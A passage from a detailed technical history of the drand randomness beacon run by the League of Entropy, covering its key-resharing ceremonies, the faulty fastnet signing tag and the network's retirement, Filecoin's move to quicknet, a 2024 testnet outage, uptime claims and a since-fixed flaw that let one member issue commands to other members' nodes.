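Resharing also cannot undo a theft of t shares from the same set, because a thief with t shares can compute the private key, which resharing leaves unchanged. The deployment instructions nonetheless compare refreshing shares to using a new private key, and the security model lists resharing as a mitigation when an attacker has corrupted a threshold of nodes. Bonneau writes that beacons of this type cannot recover from compromise and considers it prudent to replace the key periodically. That would require every verifier to install a new public key, which resharing is meant to avoid.

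### The ceremonies of 2020

One benefit of old shares surviving is that a failed ceremony need not interrupt the service. The old group keeps signing while the new shares are being made, and the new members take over at a transition time set in the new group file. If the ceremony fails before then, the nodes can carry on with the shares they already have.

The League relied on this repeatedly in 2020, as drand's notices for the testnet and mainnet show.

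| Date in 2020 | Network | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Testnet | Expand to 11 nodes | 9 nodes working |
| 20 July | Testnet | Release some members, leaving 9 nodes | 8 nodes left |
| 29 July | Testnet | Admit four members and remove two | Not completed |
| 23 September | Mainnet | Admit three members and an extra Protocol Labs node | One member shut out |
| 9 December | Mainnet | Expand from 18 to 22 nodes | A bug prevented completion |
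| 16 December | Mainnet | Repeat the December expansion | Completed |

Only the last of these six ceremonies went entirely to plan, but none of the notices reports an interruption in the random values.

In September, drand told users to expect no downtime and began resharing at 14:15 UTC. The ceremony was over by 15:59, but some nodes had trouble receiving their shares. The operators tried further ceremonies that afternoon but still could not admit Tierion. At 17:21 they reported that the service had worked throughout.

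The network grew from nine nodes in July to 18 by early December. The September notice lists only three successful additions, so some members must have added several nodes, or the League must have held another ceremony.

On 9 December the League tried to expand to 22 nodes with a threshold of 12 by adding Tierion and QRL, a foundation that develops a blockchain meant to withstand quantum computers. According to drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020), the operators started at 16:04 UTC and gave up within an hour, after more than one attempt, because of a bug. The network continued to produce and distribute random values during the attempts.

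They tried again a week later and finished in 37 minutes, according to a second notice also titled *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020). drand's *QRL joins The League of Entropy* says the League was running upgraded software by then, which may have included a fix. Tierion had waited 12 weeks since its first attempt to join mainnet.

These delays did not harm the beacon's users. They would have mattered more if the League had been trying to remove a member whose server had been hacked, because the stolen share would have remained in use until a ceremony succeeded. The failures also show that even willing operators can struggle to complete a ceremony.

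### Resharing every quarter

drand's developers advise operators to reshare often, even when the membership stays the same. This is meant to frustrate an attacker who breaks into servers one at a time. Suppose the threshold is 12 and an attacker steals one share a month. Without resharing, the attacker has enough shares after a year. If the members reshare every three months, the attacker gets only about three shares from each set and cannot combine them across sets.

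That protection disappears if operators keep their old shares. An attacker who reached a twelfth server after a year might find backups from the previous year on all 12, and one complete set of old shares would be enough to recover the key. *Chainlink DKG* (Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims for a system in which breaking into a member's server does not reveal that member's earlier shares.

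Operators also need to replace the key pair that a hacked node uses to receive encrypted messages. At the next ceremony, dealers use the public key to encrypt the pieces they send to the node. A thief who had copied the private key and obtained those messages could read the pieces and, in some cases, work out the node's new share.

*Observing Randomness* (Camou, 2022) reports that by 2022 the League usually held ceremonies every quarter, whether or not anyone joined or left. At that rate it would have held eight in 2021 and 2022, but its announcements give few dates. ZenGo, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, joined on 10 March 2021, according to drand's *ZenGo becomes the newest member of the League of Entropy* (2021). QRL had joined 12 weeks earlier, which fits a quarterly schedule.

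The evidence for 2022 is less precise. drand's *StorSwift joins the League of Entropy* (March 2022) describes quarterly votes on new members but gives no ceremony date. *2022 Year in Review & our 2023 Roadmap* (Psaras, Romailler and McClurg, 2023) lists resharing among the year's standard maintenance tasks but doesn't say how many times it happened. Camou reports that the League had postponed or cancelled some ceremonies, so there may well have been fewer than eight.

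Scheduling was a large part of the problem. Operators in different time zones all had to be at their keyboards during the same period and enter commands in the right order. Before each ceremony, they received a list of every node's network address so they could open their firewalls to one another. A node could still fail because it was running the wrong software version, could not reach the others, or had restarted halfway through. The operators coordinated by email and Slack, where such faults were hard to spot.

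In 2022 the developers built a dashboard that showed each node's software version, connections and progress through the ceremony. They used it in a round of testnet ceremonies and found connection problems that they could fix without getting everyone online together. This gave them the confidence to plan an asynchronous ceremony, in which operators could run their commands at different times over a longer period. But the dashboard could not show a new node until the ceremony had finished, so it was least useful for operators who were new, as Tierion had been in 2020.

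Even if operators can work at different times, the protocol still has deadlines for delivering messages. Breidenbach and colleagues consider it unacceptable for servers spread over a wide area to use a protocol that is secure only when messages arrive on time. In their design, the dealers post encrypted pieces through a consensus system that gives them all the same messages in the same order. The recipients do not have to send anything and can be offline during the ceremony. The design is for groups of 16 to 64, which would include the League.

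*Efficient Non-Interactive Key Refresh with Multiple Independent Refreshers for Threshold Cryptography* (Lambić, 2026) proposes giving the job of refreshing to outside parties who never sign. They would send the signers fresh fragments without coordinating with one another, and only one honest outsider would need to act between break-ins. This would make frequent refreshes easier, but the members would have to find outsiders they were willing to involve.

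The League kept its existing approach for the time being. Psaras and colleagues planned to rework the key-generation process in 2023 to make resharing more flexible, and to move the faster, unchained network from testnet to mainnet.

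## Replacing a faulty key that users had built in, 2023 to 2024

The faster, unchained network went live on 1 March 2023 under the name fastnet and produced a new value every 3 seconds. It had its own key because the developers had changed the form of the signatures.

drand's elliptic curve has two groups of points, G1 and G2. A point takes up 48 bytes in G1 and 96 in G2. On the default network, the original one with 30-second rounds, the public key is in G1 and the signatures are in G2. That suits systems with many signers, which can merge their signatures into one but have to store every signer's public key. drand has a single public key and publishes a new signature every round, so the developers swapped the groups for fastnet. Romailler, in *BLS Signature changes*, calculated that the swap would also cut the cost of checking a signature on Ethereum from 226,000 to 156,500 units of gas,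 the measure by which Ethereum charges for computation. Programs that held the default network's public key could not check the new signatures, so the League had to create a new key and run a separate network.

### A label with one wrong character

Before the nodes can sign a round's message m, they must turn it into a point H(m). *Hashing to Elliptic Curves* (Faz-Hernandez, Scott and colleagues, 2023), known as RFC 9380, sets out a standard way to do this. Every application must supply a domain separation tag, a label hashed together with the message. Two applications that hash the same message under different tags get unrelated points. An application that hashes into two groups must use a different tag for each.

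The tags for G1 and G2 are 43 characters long. The source code in Docs.rs' *drand-verify 0.6.2* shows that they differ only in the 1 or 2 in the group's name. The fastnet nodes hashed into G1 with the tag for G2. In *fastnet is being sunset, long live quicknet*, Romailler traced the mistake to a global variable in drand's code. The developers had written that code when drand signed only in G2, and both versions of the signature scheme now took their tag from the same variable.

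The small example with the private key 5 and multiplication modulo 53 can show the effect. Suppose a message hashes to 16 under the G2 tag and to 42 under the G1 tag. fastnet would publish 16^5 = 24. A verifier that follows the standard computes H(m) = 42 and accepts only 42^5 = 16, so it rejects 24.

Nobody could use this mistake to forge a signature. Under the wrong tag, messages still hash to points that no one can choose, and computing H(m)^s still requires the private key. Sharing a tag can be dangerous when one system might accept signatures meant for another, but fastnet had its own key, so its verifiers would not have accepted the default network's signatures. The mistake did harm compatibility, because a developer who used a standard BLS library with fastnet's public key would find that every signature failed to verify.

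### Why the tests passed

The League had run the new design on a testnet in February, a month before the launch. According to Romailler, drand's TypeScript client and two Rust libraries from outside developers accepted the signatures.

These checks depended on drand's own output. There were no official test vectors (worked examples with known correct answers) for BLS signatures in G1, so developers tested their verifiers against signatures that drand had produced. For example, the tests for drand-verify, which may have been one of the two Rust libraries, used signatures from Romailler, fastnet and fastnet's testnet counterpart, testnet-g. A library would pass those tests only if it had the wrong tag. The TypeScript client was no more independent, since drand's developers planned to add support for the swapped groups to it after changing drand itself.

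In June 2023 someone tried to check fastnet's signatures with a C++ implementation, failed, and reported the problem on drand's Slack. Within weeks a second team, which was building its own timelock scheme on fastnet, reported it too. The network had been live for about three months by then. Romailler concluded that test vectors should come from several different implementations and that early adopters take at least two or three months to start testing. The testnet had run for one month before launch, which gave outsiders too little time.

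### The vote to retire fastnet

The private key was sound, so the League could have kept it and corrected the tag. But every program that accepted fastnet's signatures would then have stopped working until its developer made the same correction. Romailler lists four other options the League considered.

| Option | Effect on existing users | Cost to the League and new users |
|---|---|---|
| Keep fastnet and document the fault | None | New developers have to work around the tag |
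| Add quicknet and keep fastnet running | None | 90% more load on the nodes and more code to maintain |
| Add quicknet and stop fastnet at once | Programs fail until they switch | No lasting extra load |
| Add quicknet and stop fastnet after several months | Time to switch | Extra load during those months |

The 90% figure fits the number of rounds. The default network produces two rounds a minute and fastnet produced 20, so a second fast network would raise the total from 22 to 42 a minute.

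The members voted to launch quicknet in July 2023, with the same settings as fastnet and the right tag, and to shut fastnet down that December. In the meantime they would admit no new nodes to fastnet and reduce it from 21 nodes with a threshold of 11 to 14 nodes with a threshold of 8. This spared seven nodes the extra work but weakened fastnet. Eight corrupted nodes could now forge a signature and seven absent ones could halt the network, whereas each had previously taken 11. The League planned to shut down testnet-g first, as a rehearsal.

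After fastnet stopped, the members were to delete their shares of its key. Resharing leaves old shares usable, so they had to delete shares from the earlier set of 21 as well as from the final set of 14. The key would be unusable only when fewer than 11 shares from the first set and fewer than eight from the second survived. Success therefore depended partly on the operators of the seven nodes that had left early.

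### Files locked to rounds that never come

fastnet's shutdown mattered most to people who used it for timelock encryption, which locks a file until the network signs a chosen future round. In simplified form, the sender works out that round's message m, picks a random number r and uses the network's public key X = g^s to compute an encryption key for the file:

K = e(H(m), X)^r

The sender encrypts the file with K, attaches g^r, and discards both r and K. When the network reaches the chosen round, it publishes the signature σ = H(m)^s. Anyone who has the file can then compute e(σ, g^r). This equals e(H(m), g)^(sr), which is K. Until the network publishes σ, the recipient has X and g^r but no practical way to get K from them.

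If the network stops before the chosen round, it never publishes σ and the file stays locked. Quicknet cannot unlock the file because it signs with a different private key. The sender can encrypt the original again for quicknet, but a recipient who has only the locked file has no way to open it. Romailler advised developers to tell their users to reissue any files they had locked to dates after the shutdown.

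Deleting the shares prevented anyone from using them to open such files early, but it also meant the files were lost. If the members had kept their shares, they could still have rescued the files, but any eight members could also have opened files early for as long as the shares existed. Signing the remaining rounds before deleting the shares would not have solved this, because whoever stored the signatures until their release dates could have read the files in the meantime.

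drand had encouraged people to use timelock encryption on fastnet. drand announced that it was generally available after fastnet's launch, and later that reviewers had checked its software and it was ready for production. Kudelski Security's *Audit of drand Timelock Encryption* describes one such review. An audit of the encryption software could not guarantee that the network would still exist on the date a user had chosen.

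### A shutdown date that kept moving

The League was late with the replacement. It launched quicknet's test version on 13 July 2023 but didn't launch the production network until 23 August, which left users a little over three months to switch before December.

In October, Romailler wrote that fastnet would lose three more nodes in November and would most likely stop in the first quarter of 2024. A later version of the July announcement, Romailler's *fastnet to be sunset, long live quicknet*, replaces December 2023 with "as soon as possible". It still warns users that files locked to December or later will never open.

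The testnet rehearsal was also late. *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* (McClurg, 2024) lists testnet-g among the networks still in operation that day. The last deadline drand set for users to move to quicknet was 31 October 2024, ten months later than originally planned.

fastnet probably stopped on or soon after that date, but the exact day is uncertain. On drand's current website, drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set* (2025) has a title and a one-line summary that promise the dates, followed by filler text about an unrelated widget. Its date of April 2025 says nothing about when the network stopped, since the deadline it announces had passed months earlier.

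The delay helped people who had locked files to early 2024, whether before the League's warning or despite it, because they could still open those files on time if the network was running. But each postponement gave developers a reason to doubt the next deadline.

The League could not find out how many people still needed fastnet. Anyone can copy drand's values from a public server and pass them on, and the recipients can check the signatures without contacting the League. Romailler notes that the League therefore could not see who its users were or notify them. It could publish blog posts and answer questions on Slack, but a program whose developer had moved on to other work would stop receiving values once fastnet shut down.

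### Filecoin changes its key

drand's best-known user had not built on fastnet. Filecoin was still using the default network when quicknet launched, and its move shows how much work a change of key takes when the user is well organized and under no pressure.

Filecoin's software starts with the public key and timing of a drand network built in, according to Filecoin's specification. A proposal to replace them with quicknet's, Filecoin's *FIP-0063* (FIP stands for Filecoin Improvement Proposal), required more than a new string of bytes. Filecoin divides time into epochs of 30 seconds, which had matched the default network's rounds one for one. Quicknet signs ten times in each epoch, so Filecoin had to use every tenth round and ignore the rest. For an epoch that starts at time T, in seconds since the beginning of 1970, the software takes round

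(T − 30 − 1,692,803,367)/3 + 1

where the large number is the time of quicknet's first round. For the epoch that began at 15:00 UTC on 24 April 2024, this gives round 7,055,802, and the next epoch uses round 7,055,812.

The developers also had to change what each block stores. The default network's signatures form a chain, so Filecoin had kept all of them, including those for epochs in which nobody produced a block. With quicknet, each block needs only the signature for its own epoch. Catching up after a drand outage would take 20 seconds for each missed epoch instead of 15.

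All of Filecoin's nodes had to switch at the same moment, or they would have disagreed about which blocks were valid, so the developers included the switch in a mandatory upgrade of the whole network. Filecoin's *v1.26.0* set the upgrade for 11 April 2024 and the change of drand network for one hour later. The developers then postponed the upgrade to 24 April. The date was part of the software, so in Filecoin's *Releases* they told operators who had already installed the new version to replace it before 11 April.

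Filecoin switched to quicknet eight months after the network launched. It had a formal proposal process, active developers and a way to make every operator upgrade. A small project with none of these could easily have taken longer, so the League's original timetable for fastnet looks optimistic.

The change also made old values harder to look up. *StateGetBeaconEntry uses drand client to look up round* (rvagg, 2024) explains that Filecoin had used three drand networks since its start: incentinet, then default, then quicknet. Filecoin's developers had removed the connection details of the first two from their software, and incentinet no longer existed. One function in the software still requested past values from drand's servers, and in August 2024 a user reported that it was failing. The developers changed the function to read the values from Filecoin's blockchain, which contained them, and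 released the repair in October.

A retired key therefore remains useful to anyone who needs to check old signatures. Filecoin could recover because it had stored its own copies. A user who relied on the signers to keep an archive might have lost the evidence.

### Valid signatures that nodes rejected

On 16 September 2024, many Filecoin nodes fell behind the network and reported "failed to verify beacon". The signatures from drand were valid, but the message suggested a problem there, so Filecoin's developers began investigating with drand's developers.

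The fault was in Lotus, which Trail of Bits' *Killing Filecoin nodes* (2024) describes as the official version of Filecoin's software. According to Filecoin's *Node out of sync / partial network outage* (2024), its developers had updated a BLS library, and the new version rejected valid signatures. They posted the first notice at 17:25 UTC, identified the cause by 18:39, and restored the older library. They declared the incident resolved at 19:43, 2 hours and 18 minutes after it began, though some nodes were still recovering.

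Filecoin's *Releases* dates v1.29.0, one of the affected versions, to 2 September, two weeks before the failure. Nodes that installed it early must have accepted many signatures in that time, since Filecoin uses a new one every 30 seconds. The library may therefore have failed only on rare inputs, although the incident report does not explain the delay. If so, a short test before the release would probably have passed.

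Using a mix of client software can limit such failures. Trail of Bits lists two other major Filecoin clients: Venus, which shares some of Lotus's code, and Forest, an experimental client written in another programming language. A node running Forest would probably have escaped a fault in a library written for Lotus. But so many operators ran the faulty version of Lotus that the incident became a partial outage.

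Splitting the private key among more members would not have prevented this failure or the one with fastnet. In both cases, the members signed on schedule and nobody stole a share, but the software on the two sides implemented the check differently.

### Public keys in finished products

Romailler advises developers to hard-code the network's public key, because an attacker who can replace the key can make a program accept false values. Romailler also advises them to have an easy way to switch to a new key. Doing both is hard because any mechanism that installs a new key could also install an attacker's, so it needs at least as much protection as the key itself.

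One solution is to sign the new key with the old one. The League could not do this with fastnet, whose nodes sign only round numbers, so developers had to rely on drand's website and relays for quicknet's public key. A group that signs firmware could put the new public key in an update and sign it with the old shares. It would have to do this while it still had enough working shares and before anyone else obtained t of them, because a thief with t shares could also sign a replacement key.

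Signing a successor also doesn't help devices that never receive the update. The users of fastnet were programs on internet-connected computers, and the League still found it necessary to extend the overlap by ten months. Devices that are in storage, or whose owners prefer not to update them, could need the old key for years. During that time the members would have to keep two sets of shares safe.

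Besides the public key, a manufacturer also has to build in a hash function, a tag, a message format and code for the pairing test, and a mistake in any of these can make a sound key unusable. The League could correct the tag by launching another network because its users could install new software. If a manufacturer had put fastnet's public key and the standard tag into permanent memory, as a chip maker might, the product would have rejected every fastnet signature from its first day. Testing the finished verifier against signatures from independently written software, before building it into hardware, would catch that kind of error.

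A fault like the one in Lotus is more dangerous in a device that accepts only signed updates. Filecoin's operators could install the repair within hours because the faulty library did not have to verify it first. If a device's only verifier is faulty, it might reject the update that would repair it. The owner would then need a second way to install firmware, which an attacker could also try to use.

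## The aborted ceremony of February 2024 and the uptime record

The League's own operators also struggled with new software. On 21 February 2024 they tried to reshare the testnet's keys with version 2 of drand, which the developers had been working on for more than a year. Three of the testnet's networks stopped producing values for about 45 minutes in total, and the operators abandoned the ceremony. Much of the trouble had begun long before the ceremony. McClurg published a candid post-mortem two days later.

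### Nine months of lost nodes

The testnet has its own default network, with a different key from the mainnet network of the same name. Its previous ceremony, in May 2023, had 12 nodes and a threshold of 7, so the network could lose five nodes and still sign, and by February 2024 it had lost four.

Two nodes, run by League members DIA Data and IPFS Force, failed to finish the May ceremony because of bugs that the developers already knew about and that occurred unpredictably. Ten working nodes remained.

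Another node, run by cLabs, dropped out after January 2024, when the League upgraded a different testnet, quicknet-t, to version 2. Nodes running the new version could not connect to nodes older than version 1.5.7. cLabs skipped the January ceremony, did not upgrade afterwards and gave the developers no substantive reply, so its node lost its connection to the others.

While preparing for the same ceremony, a new employee at Ken Labs ran the wrong command and overwrote the key pair that its node used on the default network. Ken Labs also had trouble with its reverse proxy, a server that forwards incoming connections to the node. The node stopped working, which left eight working nodes, one more than the threshold.

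The network kept signing through all of this, so its users had no reason to notice. But its expected reliability had collapsed. Suppose each working node is up 99% of the time, independently of the others. With eight nodes and a threshold of 7, signing stops whenever two or more are down. The chance of that at any moment is

1 − 0.99^8 − 8 × 0.01 × 0.99^7 = 0.0027, or 0.27%

The same calculation for each stage gives:

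| Working nodes | Further losses that halt signing | Chance of being unable to sign | Expected downtime per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 0.03 seconds |
| 10 | 4 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 minute |
| 9 | 3 | 1 in 12,500 | 42 minutes |
| 8 | 2 | 1 in 370 | Nearly 24 hours |

Losing a third of the nodes made the expected downtime about three million times longer. If two more nodes had failed permanently, the remaining six could not have signed or reshared. The network would then have needed a new key, unless one of the missing members repaired its node.

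The League could have regained most of the margin without repairing anything, by resharing among the eight working nodes with a threshold of 5, the lowest drand allows for a group of that size. The expected downtime would have fallen to about 21 seconds a year, but forging a signature would then have taken five corrupted nodes instead of seven. Resharing also requires a ceremony, and this network had gone about nine months without one, although the League usually held one every three months.

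### Nodes that could not talk to each other

Protocol Labs updated its nodes to the new test release first and saw no problems. IPFS Force then found that its node would not start. The company had missed out in May and so had skipped some intermediate versions, and its key file lacked a field that the new release required. The developers quickly published a fix, and other members began to update.

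As they did so, nodes started losing contact with one another. *Retro on the drand testnet outage of Feb 21, 2024* (Romailler, 2024) says that Automata Network was the first member to report errors. The developers had seen the same error message from members with badly configured proxies, and Automata used that type of proxy, so they looked for the fault there. Protocol Labs restarted its nodes and the errors disappeared, which made the problem look temporary. But other nodes reported similar errors after updating, and restarts stopped helping. By then the network was completing only occasional rounds, too few to catch up.

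The developers found the cause while helping DIA Data with its settings, when they noticed that their own nodes were exchanging unencrypted messages with DIA Data's. Version 2.0.2 had removed drand's built-in handling of encrypted connections and left that job to the members' proxies. The developers had also added a fallback to unencrypted connections, which made their tests easier to run. On the testnet, nodes used this fallback when they should have used encryption. Exchanges failed because one node would send encrypted data over a connection that the other treated as unencrypted. QRL's logs showed that its node had fallen back to unencrypted connections with every other node. The developers released another version, and the network recovered as members installed it.

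McClurg did not consider the unencrypted connections a security problem, because drand's nodes sign and verify all their messages. An eavesdropper could have read the messages but could not have altered them without being detected.

All eight nodes could have been running during the outage and still failed to sign. To complete a round, a node needs six partial signatures besides its own. In a group of eight, it can therefore lose contact with only one of its seven peers, whereas with all 12 original nodes working, it could have lost contact with five of its 11 peers. An uptime figure for each server would not have shown the problem, because the fault was in the connections between them.

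### An abort that blocked the next attempt

Once the network had caught up, the leader's node tried to generate a proposal, the file that lists which nodes will join, stay or leave. Version 2 used a different signature scheme for the nodes' own keys, so the leader had to collect a new signature from each participating node. Its software also contacted the leaving nodes by mistake, and it could not produce a valid proposal if any of those requests failed. This bug would be a particular problem for a group trying to remove a member whose server had died. The developers patched only the leader's node so that the other nodes would not need a third update.

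The leader then sent out the proposal. In version 2, nodes also relay ceremony messages to one another, and one node reported that the leader's signature on a relayed message was invalid. The leader's records showed a successful proposal, but the developers did not know whether the other nodes had accepted it. It was already past midnight for members in Asia. The developers decided to abort and start again, which the leader can do without anyone else's consent.

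McClurg later thought the operators should have checked whether every node had received the proposal before aborting the ceremony. They could have done this by running a status command. If every node had received it, the ceremony could have continued, because relaying is only a backup for nodes that have poor connections or go offline at the wrong moment.

The abort exposed another bug. Each node stores the result of the last completed ceremony and the latest state of any unfinished one. A new proposal should follow on from the completed ceremony, but after an abort the software compared the proposal with the aborted attempt and rejected it. The leader's own node refused the second proposal, and the other nodes would have refused it too. Operators had to stop their nodes, delete the stored ceremony state and restart. Some members could not stay any longer, so the League called off the ceremony.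 The testnet went back to signing with its old shares.

### One faulty release on many nodes

The downtime figures in the table assume that nodes fail independently, but the testnet's nodes did not. drand's software contributed to all four earlier losses. Bugs kept two nodes from finishing the May ceremony, and an incompatibility between versions cut off cLabs. The software also made it too easy for the Ken Labs employee to overwrite a key pair, and the developers have since added a confirmation step. On 21 February, members installed the same faulty release one after another.

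Suppose a bad update stops every node for 45 minutes once a year. The network would be unable to sign for about 0.009% of the time. That is roughly 100,000 times the downtime that independent failures would cause in a group of 12 nodes with a threshold of 7. Adding nodes that install the same update would not shorten the outage.

Spare nodes can still help when a fault spreads gradually. On 21 February, quicknet-t stayed relatively stable despite being part of the same testnet. It had held a ceremony only six weeks earlier, so it may have had more spare working nodes.

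After the failure, the developers planned to have members upgrade more gradually. A group of n nodes with a threshold of t can safely try a new release on n − t of its working nodes at a time, because the rest can sign without them. That limit was one node on the eight-node testnet. It would be nine on mainnet, with 20 nodes and the threshold of 11 that Bonneau reported in March 2025.

However, gradual upgrades require old and new versions to work together. If they cannot, a group of 20 would stop signing when ten nodes had upgraded and ten had not, since neither half would have the 11 needed to sign. Version 2 was incompatible in this way with versions before 1.5.7. The League therefore planned a mainnet ceremony on version 1.5.9 to make sure every member had passed through the necessary intermediate versions before moving to version 2. McClurg also thought the developers should have split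 version 2 into many small releases, which would have made each fault easier to isolate.

### Ceremonies that last a week

The February ceremony was the second in a row to be aborted in the effort to bring version 2 to the testnet. McClurg apologized to members for wasting their time. After many ceremonies in late 2023, everybody had "ceremony fatigue", and McClurg did not think the League could keep asking people to get up very early or go to bed very late.

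The League had wanted to solve this problem for years. In January 2023, Psaras and colleagues wrote that the new monitoring dashboard allowed asynchronous ceremonies. Thirteen months later, the League was still gathering everyone for the ceremony itself.

Version 2 separates the operators' decisions from the exchange of shares. drand's *Command-line tools* describes the steps. The leader sends a proposal, which members can inspect. New members run a command to join, and continuing members accept or reject the proposal. The leader then starts the exchange of shares, which the nodes carry out automatically. By default, members have 24 hours to finish, but the leader can set a longer limit. McClurg expected ceremonies to stay open for a week.

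An operator in Asia can therefore respond during the working day and be asleep when the nodes exchange shares. The nodes must still be online for the exchange, because drand's protocol relies on their messages arriving within a known time. "Asynchronous" describes the operators' schedule, not the protocol. If a node crashes during the exchange while its operator is asleep, nobody may be available to restart it before the deadline.

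The leader also keeps considerable control. A member's rejection does not automatically stop a ceremony, and only the leader can start the exchange of shares. Tired volunteers may be glad to leave this to one person, but it lets the leader decide how to handle objections that a formal vote would settle.

The new procedure worked quickly in at least one test. On 20 September 2024 the League ran an asynchronous ceremony to create a key for a new testnet. drand's *Testnet* (2024) said the ceremony would run over the following week, but the operators marked it complete at 10:54 UTC, a little over three hours after announcing it at 07:46.

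Evidence from mainnet is less direct, but the League has probably used version 2 to create a key in production. drand released version 2 in June 2024, and its documentation for its web interface later listed a production network called evmnet. That network must have required a key-generation ceremony and was probably the counterpart of the one tested in September. The list is not entirely reliable, since it names fastnet but not quicknet. It also doesn't show whether the members have reshared a production key with version 2, how many attempts the key generation took, how long the ceremony stayed open or whether any node was left out. The 2020 notices and McClurg's post-mortem were informative because they gave these kinds of details about ceremonies.

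### What "100% uptime" measures

McClurg and Romailler both took comfort in mainnet's 100% uptime, which the testnet exists to protect. Psaras and colleagues had also reported 100% uptime for 2022. All of them worked on drand, so the team was assessing its own service.

The uptime claim can only cover the period since the relaunch of July 2020, which took the old network offline for about a day. It also covers only whether the network produced random values, not whether its ceremonies succeeded. The League's failed attempt to expand mainnet in December 2020 therefore does not count against it, because the old shares kept working. A network could have 100% uptime while being unable to admit or remove a member.

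drand publishes measurements on a status page. On 28 February 2026, drand reported 100.0% uptime over the previous 90 days for three Protocol Labs endpoints, the public addresses from which users fetch values. For each one, the page tracked whether the interface was working and whether it was supplying fresh randomness. If the page rounds to the nearest tenth of a percent, up to about 65 minutes of downtime in 90 days could still appear as 100.0%, although the page also has a log for incidents.

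The status page omits two other public endpoints listed in drand's *Our HTTP API*, at addresses belonging to Cloudflare and secureweb3. Cloudflare's could be down for a month without affecting the uptime figures. The figures would also show an outage if all three Protocol Labs endpoints failed, even if the League kept signing and users could fetch values elsewhere.

Separate addresses don't always mean separate servers, either. When the League opened its third endpoint in July 2020, drand said the new endpoint was redirecting requests to the first. So for a time, checking both addresses would have tested much of the same equipment.

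Most users depend on relays, servers that pass on values from the nodes. drand tells operators to keep their nodes isolated from the public internet, so relays can fail while the nodes keep signing. On 4 December 2024, the mainnet nodes kept signing, but some requests for the latest value returned an old one. According to drand's *Inconsistent `/latest` caching responses* (2024), a proxy had been storing responses because drand's software did not specify how long to keep them. Users could still fetch any round by its number. The developers opened the incident at 10:56 UTC and closed it at 18:22.

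The 90-day figures also do not show how close the League is to halting. A network with a threshold of 11 still has 100% uptime if it falls from 20 working nodes to 11. drand asks all operators to report their nodes' status to the collective status page, but the February 2026 page named only Protocol Labs. The League's separate dashboard compares the group's current size with its threshold, which is a better guide to the remaining margin.

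Camou explained in 2022 that Protocol Labs' monitoring dashboard collected data through the company's own nodes, so a node that could not reach any of them might disappear from the dashboard even if it could still reach other members. Camou's design also let any member build a dashboard from its own node, and comparing several of these would help distinguish a failed node from a broken connection.

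After a halt, drand's nodes produce every round they missed, so its archive has no gaps that would reveal past downtime. A late signature is identical to one made on time. An outsider who wants to verify the uptime claim needs timestamps from someone who was watching the network.

Filecoin provides a partial independent check on drand's uptime. Its documentation warns that it cannot produce new blocks without drand, so people with money at stake would have noticed a long halt on the drand network it was using. Filecoin's developers opened a public incident in September 2024 even though drand was working, so an unreported halt of several hours is hard to believe. A delay of a few seconds could have gone unnoticed, and Filecoin's users had no reason to watch drand's other networks.

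Even if mainnet never stopped in the 43 months between the July 2020 relaunch and McClurg's post-mortem, it could still be prone to occasional halts. A network that halts at random once every two years, on average, has a 1 in 6 chance of running for 43 months without a halt.

The record is also a weak test of the threshold arithmetic. If 20 nodes failed independently and each was up 99% of the time, a network with a threshold of 11 would be unable to sign for about 50 billionths of a second a year. Any halt long enough to notice would almost certainly have a shared cause, such as a bad update. Mainnet's uptime is therefore mainly evidence that the League kept such faults from stopping it, and the testnet failure shows one way the League did so. But a shared fault can also leave signing unaffected, as the security flaw in version 2 did until a member reported it in February 2025.

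## The software flaw that could have exposed the whole key, 2024 to 2025

The flaw had been in drand since version 2 was released in June 2024. In drand's March 2025 post-mortem, McClurg called it "THE WORST KIND OF BAD". The flaw could have given a single member the whole private key, although the threshold in drand's security model was supposed to prevent that.

### Operator commands on the wrong interface

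A drand node has three interfaces. The public one supplies random values to anyone. The private one carries messages between members' nodes, and operators should use a firewall so that only other members can reach it. The control interface takes commands from the node's operator, such as to accept a new group, and should be reachable only from the machine the node runs on.

In version 1, the developers defined the private and control interfaces separately. When they rewrote the ceremony code for version 2, they combined the operator's commands and the messages between nodes in a single service, which had to run on one interface. They put it on the private interface, which let nodes exchange messages during a ceremony but also let each member send operator commands to every other member's node. The tests passed, but they would have failed if the service had been on the control interface, because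 the nodes could not have exchanged messages.

Normally, a continuing member's node signs an acceptance and sends it to the others only after its operator types the command to accept. In version 2, a rogue leader could have sent that command to all the nodes. Documentation that drand published in April 2024 lists an error for acceptances signed by the wrong node, but that check would not have caught the attack, because the victim's node would have signed the acceptance with its own key.

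### From 20 nodes to three

The attacker could not have removed everyone at once. Under the rules in the same documentation, a new group needs at least as many nodes as the old threshold. The minimum threshold, just over half the nodes, also falls as the group shrinks. For a network with 20 nodes and a threshold of 11, the fastest series of removals would have been:

| Resharing | Nodes afterwards | Lowest threshold allowed |
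|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 20 | 11 |
| 1 | 11 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |

An attacker with two of the last three nodes could have computed the private key from those two nodes' shares. A member with only one node would have been one share short, because even a group of two has a threshold of two, but it could have tried to add a second node of its own during the resharings. A member that started with four nodes would have needed only two resharings.

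The cryptography would have worked correctly throughout. In each resharing, enough holders of old shares would have dealt valid pieces that matched their commitments. Shamir's scheme guarantees that fewer than the threshold number of shares, here 11, reveal nothing about the key, but it cannot guarantee that operators know what their nodes are doing with those shares. The nodes could not tell a command sent by another member from one typed by their own operator, so one member could give consent on everyone's behalf.

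A hacker who broke into one member's server would have had the same power, since the other members' firewalls let that server in. Some nodes may also have been open to outsiders. drand's manual for version 2.0.4 says that operators may expose the private interface to the internet so that clients can fetch random values, and that this gives no access to secret information. With the flaw, exposing the interface could have given strangers access to the node's commands. The League's guidance was stricter and told operators to admit only other members and approved relays.

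A thief with the key could have opened timelocked files early, as well as predicting future values. drand's *Security Assessment of our tlock scheme* (2023) says the encryption depends partly on the threshold signature scheme and its implementation. The developers had fixed all nine problems the auditors found in the timelock software, but those fixes could not protect files from someone who held the network's private key.

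### A report from another member

An engineer at StorSwift who goes by version513 reported the flaw on 18 February 2025. StorSwift is a cloud company that drand had welcomed in 2022 as the League's first partner from China. The engineer was writing an independent version of drand in the programming language Rust and found the flaw while studying the original code. Randamu, the company that then maintained drand, released a corrected version the next day and began distributing it to the League.

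The developers fixed the flaw by splitting the service in two. They kept the operator's commands on the control interface and left only the messages between nodes on the private one.

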